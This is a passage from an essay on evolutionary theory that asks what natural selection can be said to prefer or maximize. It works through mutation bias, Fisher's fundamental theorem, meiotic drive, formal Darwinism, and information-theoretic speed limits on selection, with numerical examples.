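Citrate use rarely evolved under Lenski's daily routine, but a later experiment produced it repeatedly in bacteria that had little else to eat. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food instead of an extra one. They obtained 46 independent mutants that could use it, some after as few as 12 generations.

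Citrate users did very well in the one population of the twelve that had them, so selection would probably have favoured them in the other eleven too. Those eleven populations lacked a variant for selection to act on. An observer who concluded from them that selection disfavours citrate use would have mistaken a lack of ability for a preference.

### When few variants arise

The opposite mistake is to infer that selection favours an outcome over the alternatives when populations keep reaching it only because the same mutation keeps happening. Recurring mutation threatens premise 4, since a list of common mutations might predict the outcome as well as any description of a target.

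Suppose mutation A arises ten times as often as mutation B, but B gives three times the advantage. A new mutation's chance of escaping early loss is roughly proportional to its advantage. If beneficial mutations are so rare that the first to escape takes over, the odds are 10 to 3 in favor of A, so A will take over about 77% of the time. Ranking the two by how often populations end up with them would then put A first, although B is fitter. In a very large population, where both mutations arise constantly, B should usually take over.

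The most direct control is to let mutations accumulate with almost no selection. Biologists do this by repeatedly growing a new bacterial colony from a single cell chosen at random from the previous one. That cell passes on its mutations whether they are helpful or mildly harmful, so the mutations that build up are roughly those that arise without selection.

Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *Tempo and Mode of Genome Evolution in a 50,000-Generation Experiment*, using 264 genomes they sequenced from Lenski's twelve populations and lines that had evolved almost without selection. Mutations that change a protein were more common in Lenski's populations, as were several other kinds likely to affect how a cell works. If such mutations simply tended to arise more often, both groups would have shown it. The researchers concluded that selection had favoured most of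 the mutations that became common in populations with a normal mutation rate.

Measured mutation rates can also show how much each cause contributed. All twelve of Lenski's populations lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper, Schneider and colleagues investigated why in *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli B* (2001). A mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes causes their deletion in about 5 in 100,000 cells per generation, which is an unusually high rate for a mutation. But bacteria without the genes also grew 1–2% better on glucose.

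Mutation alone, at that rate, would have removed the genes from only about 10% of each population in 2,000 generations. If the loss also gave an advantage of 1.5% per generation, and no other mutations interfered, it would reach half the population in about 380 generations and 99% in about 685. The outcome therefore required selection, while the high mutation rate ensured that all twelve populations had cells without the genes early.

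To confirm that losing the genes caused the advantage, the researchers put working ribose genes back into two of the mutants. They also deleted the genes from another strain by a different method. In each comparison, the bacteria without the genes did better on glucose.

Several freshwater populations of sticklebacks have lost their pelvic fins through deletions of the same stretch of DNA, which controls a gene called *Pitx1*. *DNA Fragility in the Parallel Evolution of Pelvic Reduction in Stickleback Fish* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that this stretch breaks unusually easily. Its fragility could explain why the fins were so often lost this way, but not why fish without them became common only in certain lakes.

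At the level of exact genetic changes, the influence of mutation seems to be general. In *Mutation Bias Shapes the Spectrum of Adaptive Substitutions*, Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022) analysed thousands of protein changes from cases of adaptation in yeast, *E. coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. They found that each kind of mutation appeared among these changes roughly in proportion to how often it arises. When two populations share an exact mutation, an observer should therefore attribute the match only partly to selection.

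A shortage of variants explains much less when a population already contains many. Tai's crustaceans had heritable variation in sex ratio, since earlier breeding had moved the ratio both up and down. A tendency for mutations to produce more males might have helped the female-biased lines return to balance, but it would have kept the male-biased lines from returning.

A field experiment with thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, used existing variation in the same way. Wu, Bellagio and colleagues describe it in *Rapid adaptation and extinction across climates in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments of Arabidopsis thaliana* (2025). They sowed the same mixture of seeds in more than 30 gardens across Europe, the Levant and North America, and sequenced DNA from about 70,000 surviving plants over five years.

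Allele frequencies changed similarly in replicate populations in the same climate and differently in contrasting climates. Every garden began with the same variants, so the supply of variants can't explain why the climates produced different results. Drift can't easily explain why the replicates changed similarly. The changes were more predictable in some places than in others. In warm climates, populations that changed predictably tended to survive, while erratic changes were an early sign that a population would die out.

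## What natural selection can be said to prefer

No fixed ranking of alleles could have predicted how the thale cress evolved in contrasting climates. A single preference ordering that described natural selection everywhere would have to rank types by something more general than their genes, and fitness is the obvious candidate.

### The charge of circularity

An observer learns what a dog prefers by watching what it chooses, and seems to learn which organisms are fit by watching which survive and breed. If there is no other way to tell which are fit, "selection prefers fitter types" may mean only that the types that increased did increase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the success of Darwin's explanation depends on what "fitness" means. Defining it as *expected* reproductive success keeps the term from being empty, but an observer still needs a way to know how much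 success to expect.

One way to test a claim about what natural selection prefers is to estimate fitness from one generation and use the estimate to predict the next. If an allele's carriers had 3% more offspring than the others this year, the allele should keep spreading at that rate while conditions stay the same, but this prediction could be wrong. This method keeps the evidence for the estimate separate from the evidence used to test it, as Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson requires.

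A better way is to predict fitness from an organism's design and environment before it has any offspring. For example, some bacteria make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, so a biologist can predict that they will outgrow ordinary bacteria in a flask containing the drug. If the ordinary bacteria grow faster, the biologist was wrong. In a flask without the drug, the bacteria that make the enzyme may do slightly worse, because making it takes resources. The charge of circularity is less serious for fitness than for an animal's preferences, because nobody can yet predict a dog's preferences from its brain.

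If we accept this reply, though, "selection prefers fitter types" predicts very little until someone has worked out what makes a type fitter in the case at hand. This is because, as Fodor argued and Sober partly agreed, there is little to say about what all cases of selection have in common.

Two outcomes can also tie in fitness even though a kind designer would prefer one of them. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. *An Alien God* points out that a painless death would not change how many young they leave, so selection does not favour it over a slow and painful one.

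### One gene and Fisher's theorem

Many biologists have gone beyond ranking types and claimed that natural selection raises the mean fitness of whole populations. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this as a landscape in which height stands for a population's mean fitness and selection pushes the population uphill. If he was right, an observer could rank populations by mean fitness and predict that each would move up the ranking.

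The simplest models do behave like this. Suppose that a gene has two alleles, A and a, and that organisms with two, one or no copies of A have fitnesses of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Allele A makes up 10% of the copies. If the population mates at random, 1% of its members have two copies of A, 18% have one and 81% have none. Mean fitness is

$$\bar W = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 0.9 + 0.81 \times 0.8 = 0.820$$

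After one generation of selection, A's share rises from 10% to 11.1% and mean fitness rises to about 0.822. Both keep rising until every copy is A and mean fitness is 1.

R. A. Fisher believed that he had found a general law behind such cases and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. His *fundamental theorem of natural selection* (1930) equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the *additive genetic variance* in fitness. This is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effect of each allele. For separate generations, the theorem becomes

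$$\Delta_F \bar W = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance and $\Delta_F \bar W$ is the increase that Fisher had in mind. In the example, each copy of A adds 0.1 to fitness, so the variance is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0018$. Dividing by 0.820 gives 0.0022, which is exactly the rise from 0.8200 to 0.8222.

Selection can lower mean fitness, as Fisher himself showed with an example in 1941, even though his theorem seems to rule this out because a variance can't be negative. Wright and other early readers took the theorem that way. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes how George Price resolved the puzzle in 1972. Price read the theorem as covering only the part of the change that would occur if each allele kept its average effect on fitness while the allele frequencies changed.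 In the one-gene example the effects do stay the same, so this part is the whole change, but in most populations the effects change too.

### When selection lowers mean fitness

Suppose a population contains cooperators and defectors, which reproduce asexually and meet at random in pairs. Two cooperators that meet have 3 offspring each, and two defectors that meet have 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none.

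If 90% of the population are cooperators, they average 2.7 offspring and the defectors average 4.6, so mean fitness is 2.89. In the next generation the cooperators' share drops to about 84%, and mean fitness falls to about 2.82. After eight generations fewer than 1% of the population cooperate, and mean fitness is close to 1, the lowest that any mixture of the two types can have. The model has no drift or mutation, and nothing outside the population has changed, so selection alone is responsible for the decline.

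Fisher's theorem still holds here. If the two types had kept their averages of 2.7 and 4.6, the shift towards defectors would have raised mean fitness by 0.112, as the theorem requires. But the extra defectors lower both types' averages, which reduces mean fitness by 0.187, for a net fall of 0.075. Birch's *Fitness maximization* compares selection in such cases to someone who pushes a population uphill with one hand and reshapes the landscape with the other.

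Trees may be a real example. A slightly taller tree gets more light by shading its neighbours, so tallness spreads. Once every tree is tall, they all grow trunks with energy that could have gone into seeds, and none gets more light than when they were all short.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, proposed in 2008 that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, if an allele's environment includes all the other genes in the population. On this view, the 0.112 is the effect of selection and the rest is a change in the environment. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment of this kind, because selection consists of changing gene frequencies. The proposal therefore exempts the cases in which selection fails to raise mean fitness. Birch's objection seems right for anyone who wants to predict where a population will go, because that depends on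 the total change, not only on the 0.112.

Mean fitness can fall even when no organism's fitness depends on what others do. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any fitness peak. This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. An allele may help a parent because of the parent's other genes, then harm offspring that inherit it without them.

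### Types that beat each other in a circle

A population can also keep changing without approaching any end state. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types, which Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in 1996. Orange-throated males are aggressive, hold large territories, and take females from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories, which are too large to guard well. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely and so keep the yellow males out. Each type therefore tends to spread when the type it beats is common, and once it becomes common itself, the type that beats it tends to spread.

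Benjamin Kerr and colleagues found a similar circle in *E. coli* in 2002. One strain makes a poison called colicin and is immune to it, a second is immune but makes no poison, and a third is sensitive. The poison-making strain kills the sensitive one. The immune strain outgrows the poison-making one because making poison slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the immune one because immunity slows growth too. When the bacteria competed only with their neighbours on a surface, all three strains survived, each spreading into areas held by the strain it could beat. In a well-mixed flask, the poison-making strain killed the sensitive bacteria and then lost to the immune strain, which was the only one left.

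Mean fitness does not help predict such changes. Suppose the winner of each contest has 2 offspring and the loser has none, while two members of the same type have 1 each. Every contest then produces 2 offspring, so mean fitness is 1 whatever the mixture of types. If one type makes up 60% of the population and the others 20% each, the type that beats the common one will grow to 28% in a generation and the third type will shrink to 12%, while mean fitness stays at 1.

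A population can go round in a circle even if selection has consistent preferences, just as the jailer's prisoner can have consistent preferences and still make changing choices. An observer can rank combinations of type and circumstances, for example by placing blue males above yellow ones when yellow males are common. This ranking contains no cycle and predicts which type will spread next. But it doesn't identify a set of populations that selection approaches from many starting points, so it gives a preference but no target. Yudkowsky is right that a population going round in a circle isn't, as a whole, optimizing anything, even though selection favours the better replicator at every step.

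### Genes that spread by harming their carriers

Unlike in the examples so far, a type can spread even when its members don't have more offspring. In sexual species, each of an organism's two copies of a gene normally has a 50% chance of passing to any given offspring, but some genes pass to more than half of the offspring.

Some X chromosomes disable sperm that carry a Y. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reports that males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* with such a chromosome produce far fewer working sperm than normal males. The chromosome spreads even though it does not benefit the fly.

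Suppose that a rare cheating gene reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring instead of 50%, but that its carriers have 20% fewer offspring than the others. Each carrier passes on $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ copies for every 0.5 that a carrier of a fair and harmless gene would pass on. The cheating gene therefore becomes 44% more common each generation at first, even though it makes every carrier less fit.

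A gene like this can destroy the population it spreads through. Suppose a Y chromosome makes its carriers father only sons, who inherit it and find mates as easily as other males do. Each carrier therefore has twice as many sons as an ordinary male. If one male in a thousand carries it, about half of all males will carry it after 10 generations, and 97% after 15. By then only about 1.5% of births will be female. Each female would need about 68 surviving young to replace herself, which few animals could manage. W. D. Hamilton discussed Y chromosomes of this kind in the same 1967 paper as his work on wasps.

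Until the population dies out, the winning chromosome leaves more copies than its rivals at every step. A ranking by number of copies therefore predicts what happens, while rankings by the fitness of organisms or the survival of the population do not. Someone who thought selection preferred survival would be badly wrong about this population, but they might not notice, because populations that died out this way are no longer there to observe.

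### Genes, organisms and groups

Yudkowsky dealt with the conflict between foxes and rabbits by treating each population as having its own evolution. But cheating genes also create conflict within a single population, and even a single animal, so anyone who says that selection prefers something has to say whether they are ranking genes, organisms or groups.

The answers often agree. *An Alien God* describes a gene that leads an animal to give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. A full brother has a one in two chance of inheriting the same copy from a parent, so the gene loses 1 unit and gains 1.5 on average. Biologists account for such cases with *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, and gives more weight to closer relatives. West and Gardner report in *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* that critics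 consider inclusive fitness just one of many ways to calculate when a trait will spread.

If the brother instead has the same mother but an unrelated father, helping him has a different value for each half of the animal's genome. If a gene came from the mother, the brother again has an even chance of carrying it, so the gene gains 1.5 from helping and loses 1. If it came from the father, the brother can't have inherited that copy, so the gene loses 1 and gains nothing. For the animal as a whole, the brother counts a quarter, so helping gains 0.75, which is less than the 1 it loses.

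These differences matter biologically because some genes behave differently depending on which parent they came from. *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014) argues that organisms can be treated as optimizers when their genes agree about what is best, but that genes often disagree when relatives are involved. The biologist Alan Grafen would identify the organism's interests with those of the largest set of genes with shared interests. The paper objects that sometimes no set is large enough to predominate, and suggests treating the organism as an arbiter between competing interests.

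The inferred preference also depends on whether groups or individuals are ranked. Members of a group of cooperators average 3 offspring each and members of a group of defectors average 1, so the cooperators' group ranks first. Within any mixed group, however, defectors have more offspring than cooperators. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen therefore distinguish group selection, a change in gene frequencies, from group adaptation, in which the group is designed to do something. Competition between groups may favour cooperation without making the group behave as if it had one purpose.

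In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) allows biologists to treat a group as an agent only if competition within it is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. The cells of one body are nearly such a group. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described as serving its own inclusive fitness or as taking part in the body's response to an infection. Gardner sees no need to choose, because both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

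Okasha disagrees about some of these cases. A herd of deer can run fast simply because every deer in it can, so in Okasha's view the speed belongs to the deer and isn't an adaptation of the herd, even if the deer are clones. Gardner replies that he wants to know when biologists can predict a group's traits by asking what would be best for the group, not how to classify those traits. Gardner's question is more useful to an observer trying to infer a preference from results, though it leaves several equally good descriptions of a clonal group.

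### Unity of purpose

Okasha proposes that an organism resembles an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, usually its fitness. Only a whole organism can have a goal, although a single trait can have a function. An organism whose traits work against one another does not resemble an agent.

The X chromosome that kills sperm is one of Okasha's examples of disunity. Another is an ant infected with a parasitic worm, the lancet liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. An observer who assumed that all the ant's behaviour served its survival would be baffled by the climb. In his third example, which is hypothetical, a gene causes a mouse to kill any of her pups that don't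 carry it. Such a gene could spread, but the goal of leaving surviving young would not explain the mouse's behaviour.

Okasha thinks that most organisms are unified enough for the description to work, because they have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict, such as the fair division of genes among sperm and eggs. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes in his 2018 book on the subject that organisms show unity of purpose more readily than genes or groups do.

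Gardner is more willing to treat genes as agents, but by "gene" he means a particular piece of DNA in one body. An allele exists in many bodies, and came from the mother in some and from the father in others. A particular piece of DNA came from just one parent, so only it can have the interests that biologists attribute to genes inherited from mothers or fathers.

None of this makes natural selection an agent. Okasha writes that Darwinism rules out goals in the evolutionary process but not in the organisms it produces. The disagreement with people who call selection an optimizer is real, but partly verbal. "More copies in present conditions" is a ranking that predicts outcomes, so it counts as a preference ordering. But if having a goal requires a fixed end that the process approaches by varied routes, Okasha is right about many populations, including those that cycle through the same states.

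### The debate over maximizing organisms

Behavioural ecologists usually ask what would be best for an animal and then check whether it does that. Grafen has spent years looking for a mathematical justification of this practice. Birch judges whether he found one by separating four claims people make when they say selection maximizes fitness.

| | Where populations come to rest | Which way populations move |
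|---|---|---|
| **Mean fitness** | Only at a peak of mean fitness | Towards higher mean fitness |
| **Fitness of individuals** | Only when every organism has the best feasible traits | Towards that state |

The claims are independent. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist the disease, while people with two copies develop a serious form of anaemia. Suppose fitness is 1 for people with one copy, 0.9 for people with none and 0.2 for people with two. The population settles when the allele makes up one ninth of all copies of the gene. Mean fitness is then at its peak, about 0.911, but only about 20% of people have the fittest combination.

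Grafen is mainly concerned with the bottom row of the table. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, he argues that population geneticists who think selection maximizes nothing have misunderstood what maximizing fitness means. The example of the cooperators and defectors supports him. When everyone defects, mean fitness is as low as it can be, but each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do, because it has 1 offspring and would have none if it cooperated.

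His *formal Darwinism* project connects the equations for gene frequencies with the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. It relies on two ideas. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some heritable quantity, real or hypothetical, would change in the next generation. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some feasible trait if it were present. Grafen proved four links:

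1. If every organism has the best feasible traits, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
3. If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to how closely the gene goes with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best feasible traits.

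The proofs assume fair inheritance, no mutation, and organisms that all face the same challenges. The first version also excluded social behaviour, which Grafen later covered by replacing individual fitness with inclusive fitness.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show where populations settle. The sickle-cell population has settled, yet there is still scope for selection because people differ in fitness. A population with neither scope nor potential can also change. This happens if every member has one copy each of alleles A and B, and this is the best combination. After one round of random mating, half the offspring will have two copies of the same allele. If their fitness is 0.8, mean fitness will fall from 1 to 0.9. The links don't show which way populations move in the long run either, since the third link holds at every step even if a population is moving in a circle.

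Peter Hammerstein's *streetcar theory* offers a way to keep part of the idea. It compares a population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell population is at a temporary stop, and a mutation that gave malaria resistance without anaemia would set it moving again. At the final stop, each organism would be doing the best it could given what the others did. But reaching that stop depends on the right mutations arising before the environment changes, and no theorem can guarantee that they will.

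Grafen's project still has difficulty with fitness that depends on the mix of types in a population. Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* that in such cases selection typically doesn't maximize mean fitness, and probably doesn't maximize anything closely related to it. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested counting the current mix as part of every organism's environment. An organism then has a best option at any moment, but that option may change as soon as selection acts, so we can say what selection favours now but not where it will lead. Airoldi and Saborido (2020) examine a different weakness, the project's premise that natural selection is the only force shaping organisms' traits.

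Gardner thinks critics ask too much of these results. In his view, Fisher's theorem is valuable because it identifies the organism as the agent and fitness as its aim, and it was never meant to show that organisms are perfect. To predict how a trait will vary between species, a biologist needs to know where its optimum lies, but doesn't have to believe that any species has reached it. He adds that scientists often assume things that don't exist, such as perfectly straight lines, because the assumptions produce good predictions.

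Gardner and Birch largely agree on the practical question. Birch accepts that asking what would be best for an organism can generate useful hypotheses, even without a universal law of maximization. They still disagree about whether the theorem justifies choosing the organism's fitness as the thing to maximize. Birch's argument is stronger, because the increase in the theorem is only part of the effect of selection and so can't establish what the whole process favours. Gardner's choice of agent therefore has to be justified by how well it predicts, and it often predicts well.

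Selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions, so Birch suggests that if a population's traits are close to the best feasible ones, those conditions probably held in its past. A biologist who finds a near-optimal trait can ask how the ancestors mated, whether their surroundings stayed the same for long enough, and whether useful mutations were available, and then look for independent evidence of each.

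## How much natural selection can achieve

Even when selection clearly favours an allele, the allele needs time to spread, and other members of the population have to die or fail to reproduce. Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to calculate how much selection can achieve in each generation.

### The price of ten bits

Under drift alone, an allele carried by one member in 1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 100%, which biologists call *fixation*. If selection takes it to fixation, that counts as 10 bits of optimization. Taking an allele from frequency $p$ to fixation gains $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that something would occur by chance. This measure is optimization power with drift as the baseline, and it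 predates Yudkowsky's essays by 47 years.

Suppose each pair has four young and only two survive. If all the young that die lack a particular allele, its frequency doubles every generation, so an allele that starts at 1 in 1,024 reaches everyone after ten generations. Discarding half the young therefore supplies at most one bit per generation to a single allele.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had worked out the price in 1957. If non-carriers are slightly more likely to die, by a fraction $s$, then deaths for lack of the allele remove a share $s(1-p)$ of the population each generation. The allele's frequency rises by about $sp(1-p)$. Dividing one by the other shows that each small rise $dp$ costs $dp/p$, so the total cost is

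$$\int_{p_0}^{1} \frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

For an allele that starts at 1 in 1,024, selective deaths add up to 6.9 times the size of the population. The advantage $s$ cancels out, so a more useful allele spreads faster, but about as many individuals die along the way. Haldane thought that 30 times the population size was typical, because many alleles start rarer or have effects that are partly hidden when an organism carries only one copy. With that total, a species that can spare 10% of its members each generation can replace one allele about every 300 generations.

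The cost of selection is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 population sizes, per bit, so Kimura could convert it into information. He took a cost of 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits, and estimated that animals had gained about $10^8$ bits since the Cambrian period began about 500 million years ago. He derived the 0.199, rather than measuring it, from his hypothesis that evolution tends to minimize the total fitness a population loses to harmful mutations and to the replacement of alleles.

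The deaths Haldane counted need not be extra deaths, though. If 2,000 frogs hatch in a pond that can feed 1,000, half of them will die whether or not they differ genetically. Selection then only changes which ones die, so it can act without shrinking the population.

### Worden's limit and MacKay's model

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995. If pairs have an average of $N$ offspring, a species can gain no more than about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits of information per generation in the long run. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Worden measures information in a species' observable traits, not in its DNA. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the spread of its members' weights halves.

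The limit allows short bursts of rapid change. For example, a mole's descendants could regain eyes within a few generations if moles still had the genes for building them and those genes were only switched off.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay proposed a model in which selection can go much faster. Each genome has $G$ sites, each either right or wrong, and an organism's fitness is the number that are right. Every generation the population doubles, and then the fitter half survives.

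In a population of 1,000 random genomes with 10,000 sites each, the average genome has 5,000 sites right and the best probably has about 5,160. If the organisms copy themselves exactly and selection discards the worse half each generation, only copies of the best genome remain after about ten generations. Picking the best of 1,000 provides 10 bits of information, so selection has gained about one bit per generation. Further progress requires new mutations, and MacKay found that these also allow at most about one bit per generation.

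With sexual reproduction, parents' genomes mix, and some offspring have more sites right than either parent. The number of right sites initially has a standard deviation of 50, so discarding the worse half raises the average by about 40. Mixing then restores much of the variation for the next round of selection. By MacKay's equations, a very large population would have every site right after about 250 generations. Only one genome in $2^{10{,}000}$ is that good, so selection has gained 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation, by discarding only half the young each time.

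This is possible because the organisms that die have more wrong sites than average, so each death removes many wrong alleles at once. Haldane assumed that each allele required its own set of deaths. MacKay's rate grows with the square root of $G$, and for a genome of $10^8$ bits it could reach about 10,000 bits per generation. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) proves, for a related model with an infinite population, that sex makes selection a more efficient optimizer of mean fitness.

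Worden objects that MacKay counted correct sites in the genome instead of observable traits. But if each site controlled a separate visible trait, as in Worden's example of eye colour, his own measure would also rise by 10,000 bits, so the limit would fail under his definition too.

His other objection is stronger. In MacKay's model, every right site adds the same amount to fitness, whatever the rest of the genome is like. But real enzymes work in chains, and a chain fails if one enzyme does. Worden argues that fitness is therefore more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This is a good objection for eyes and enzymes, but not for every case where fitness is a product. If each right site multiplied fitness by 1.01, the same half of the population would survive as in MacKay's model, because multiplying and adding would rank the genomes in the same order.

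Worden also considers a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The organ is far too improbable to appear at once, so he divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance, and with a 2% advantage it spreads to half the population in about 130 generations. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the wait for useful mutations.

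Sex can speed up the spread of the stages if each is useful without the others, because recombination lets all ten spread at the same time. The whole organ could then take little longer than one stage. Worden says he can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread, but his arithmetic still holds if each stage is useful only after the one before it.

### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what mutation and drift would produce. They prove that the gain per generation can't exceed

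$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. $C$ is the cost of selection, a measure in bits of how much fitness varies within the population, and the brackets denote its average. If selection discards half the population, $C$ is 1 bit. Producing the next generation involves $kN$ choices of a parent, and each choice can contribute up to $C$ bits.

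The limit is about $N$ times higher than the early limits, but a population gets close to it only when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one bacterium in 1,024 carries an allele and only carriers can reproduce. The allele takes over in one generation, which gains 10 bits and also uses 10 bits. All 1,024 choices of a parent had the same effect, so most were redundant. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, which according to Hledík and colleagues is why their limits were so strict.

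| Calculation | What it counts as information | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Improbability of fixation by chance | 0.29, as a typical rate |
| Worden | Narrowing of observable traits | At most 1, with four offspring per pair |
| MacKay | Right sites in the genome | Up to about 10,000, for a genome of $10^8$ bits |
| Hledík and colleagues | Shift away from the results of mutation and drift | At most 600, for 20,000 choices of a parent at a cost of 0.03 each |

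At 600 bits per generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

### Keeping what selection has gained

Copying errors keep damaging genes that already work, so part of selection's effect goes into preserving them. Under a traditional rule, each harmful mutation, however mild, causes one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one.

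In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) combined this rule with a limit of one bit per generation for mammals. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million, so he concluded that selection could preserve at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so by his figures nearly all of them had to be junk.

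He then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it gave a different result. Wei Dai, another programmer, rewrote it and found that the amount of information selection could preserve grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. According to a summary on LessWrong, the argument was wrong because one death can remove more than one mutation, even if each mutation causes one death. If genomes carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 100, removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by about 80. The population can therefore withstand about 80 new mutations per genome each generation.

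With one error per 100 million bases, the inverse-square rule would allow about $10^{16}$ bases, over three million times the human genome. That figure is far too high for real mammals, because the rule assumes that selection always removes exactly the worst half.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a different objection in the comments. He suggested that selection might choose only a few bits directly while many more become useful. For example, a cell may copy a whole gene by accident, and a few changes to the copy can produce a second useful gene. Yudkowsky agreed that useful DNA could grow quickly this way, but replied that every useful base still needs protection from copying errors. His reply relied on the same arithmetic as the 25-megabyte figure.

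Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but still thought that real species gain information slowly, since nobody sees them gain thousands of bits per generation. Later evidence also counts against his figure. Rands and colleagues (2014) estimated that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome, or about 250 million bases.

Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection is also the most efficient way to preserve information. They simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each and a 1% advantage for the better allele at each site. After the population settled, each site had the better allele only about two-thirds of the time. That amounts to 0.088 bits per site, or 88 bits in total, and preserving it required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. This is about 71,000 bits preserved per unit of selection, whereas strong selection on each site would have preserved about 1,400. How much information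 a real genome can hold is still an open question.

### Small advantages and fitness valleys

Kimura's 10 bits apply only to an allele that succeeds, and most new alleles fail. Hledík and colleagues' formula gives an average gain, over successes and failures, of only about 0.27 bits for a new allele with a 3% advantage in a population of about 1,000.

Smaller advantages can have almost no effect on which alleles become fixed. As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when the advantage multiplied by the population size is well below 1. For example, in an asexual species with a population of 1,000, a new allele with an advantage of 1 in 100,000 has a 0.101% chance of fixation, against 0.100% for a neutral one. In a population of 10 million, its chance is 200 times that of a neutral allele. Selection prefers the better allele in both populations but has almost no ability to promote it in the smaller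 one.

Drift became central to Kimura's later work. In 1968 he calculated that a typical mammal species replaces a DNA base about every two years, far faster than Haldane's limit on selection seemed to allow, and concluded that many of these changes must be neutral. His argument is weaker if one death can remove several harmful alleles, but he had other evidence. *Recent development of the neutral theory viewed from the Wrightian tradition* (Kimura, 1991) presents later data supporting drift and mutation as the main causes of molecular evolution.

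A large advantage can also be out of reach if every route to it passes through a *fitness valley*, meaning intermediate types that are less fit. Suppose that two mutations each lower fitness by 1% on their own but together raise it by 3%, and that each occurs once in 100 million births. Selection keeps carriers of each mutation down to about one in a million. In an asexual population of a million, the pair would take an average of about 800 million generations to arise and escape early loss. In a population of 10 billion bacteria, it would take about 80,000. If the advantage required a third mutation, and every incomplete combination lowered fitness by 1%, the wait would be roughly 300,000 times longer.

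Very small populations can also cross fitness valleys by genetic drift. Among 100 asexual organisms, an allele that lowers fitness by 1% is still about a third as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. Sewall Wright suggested that small, partly isolated groups could cross valleys this way and then spread their better combinations of alleles to the rest of the species. Biologists disagree about how often this has happened.

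The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx, is a popular example of a design that selection has failed to improve. On the left side, it runs down the neck with a larger nerve, loops under the aorta near the heart, and climbs back up. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long, although the larger nerve passes close to the larynx on its way down. In fish, the equivalent nerve runs directly to the gills, behind an artery. As the neck lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each small extension did little harm, whereas moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a change in how the embryo develops.

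People dispute how much of the detour is waste. The nerve also sends branches to the windpipe and gullet, as defenders of intelligent design point out, but that doesn't explain why the fibres for the larynx have to go the same way, and another nerve reaches the larynx directly.

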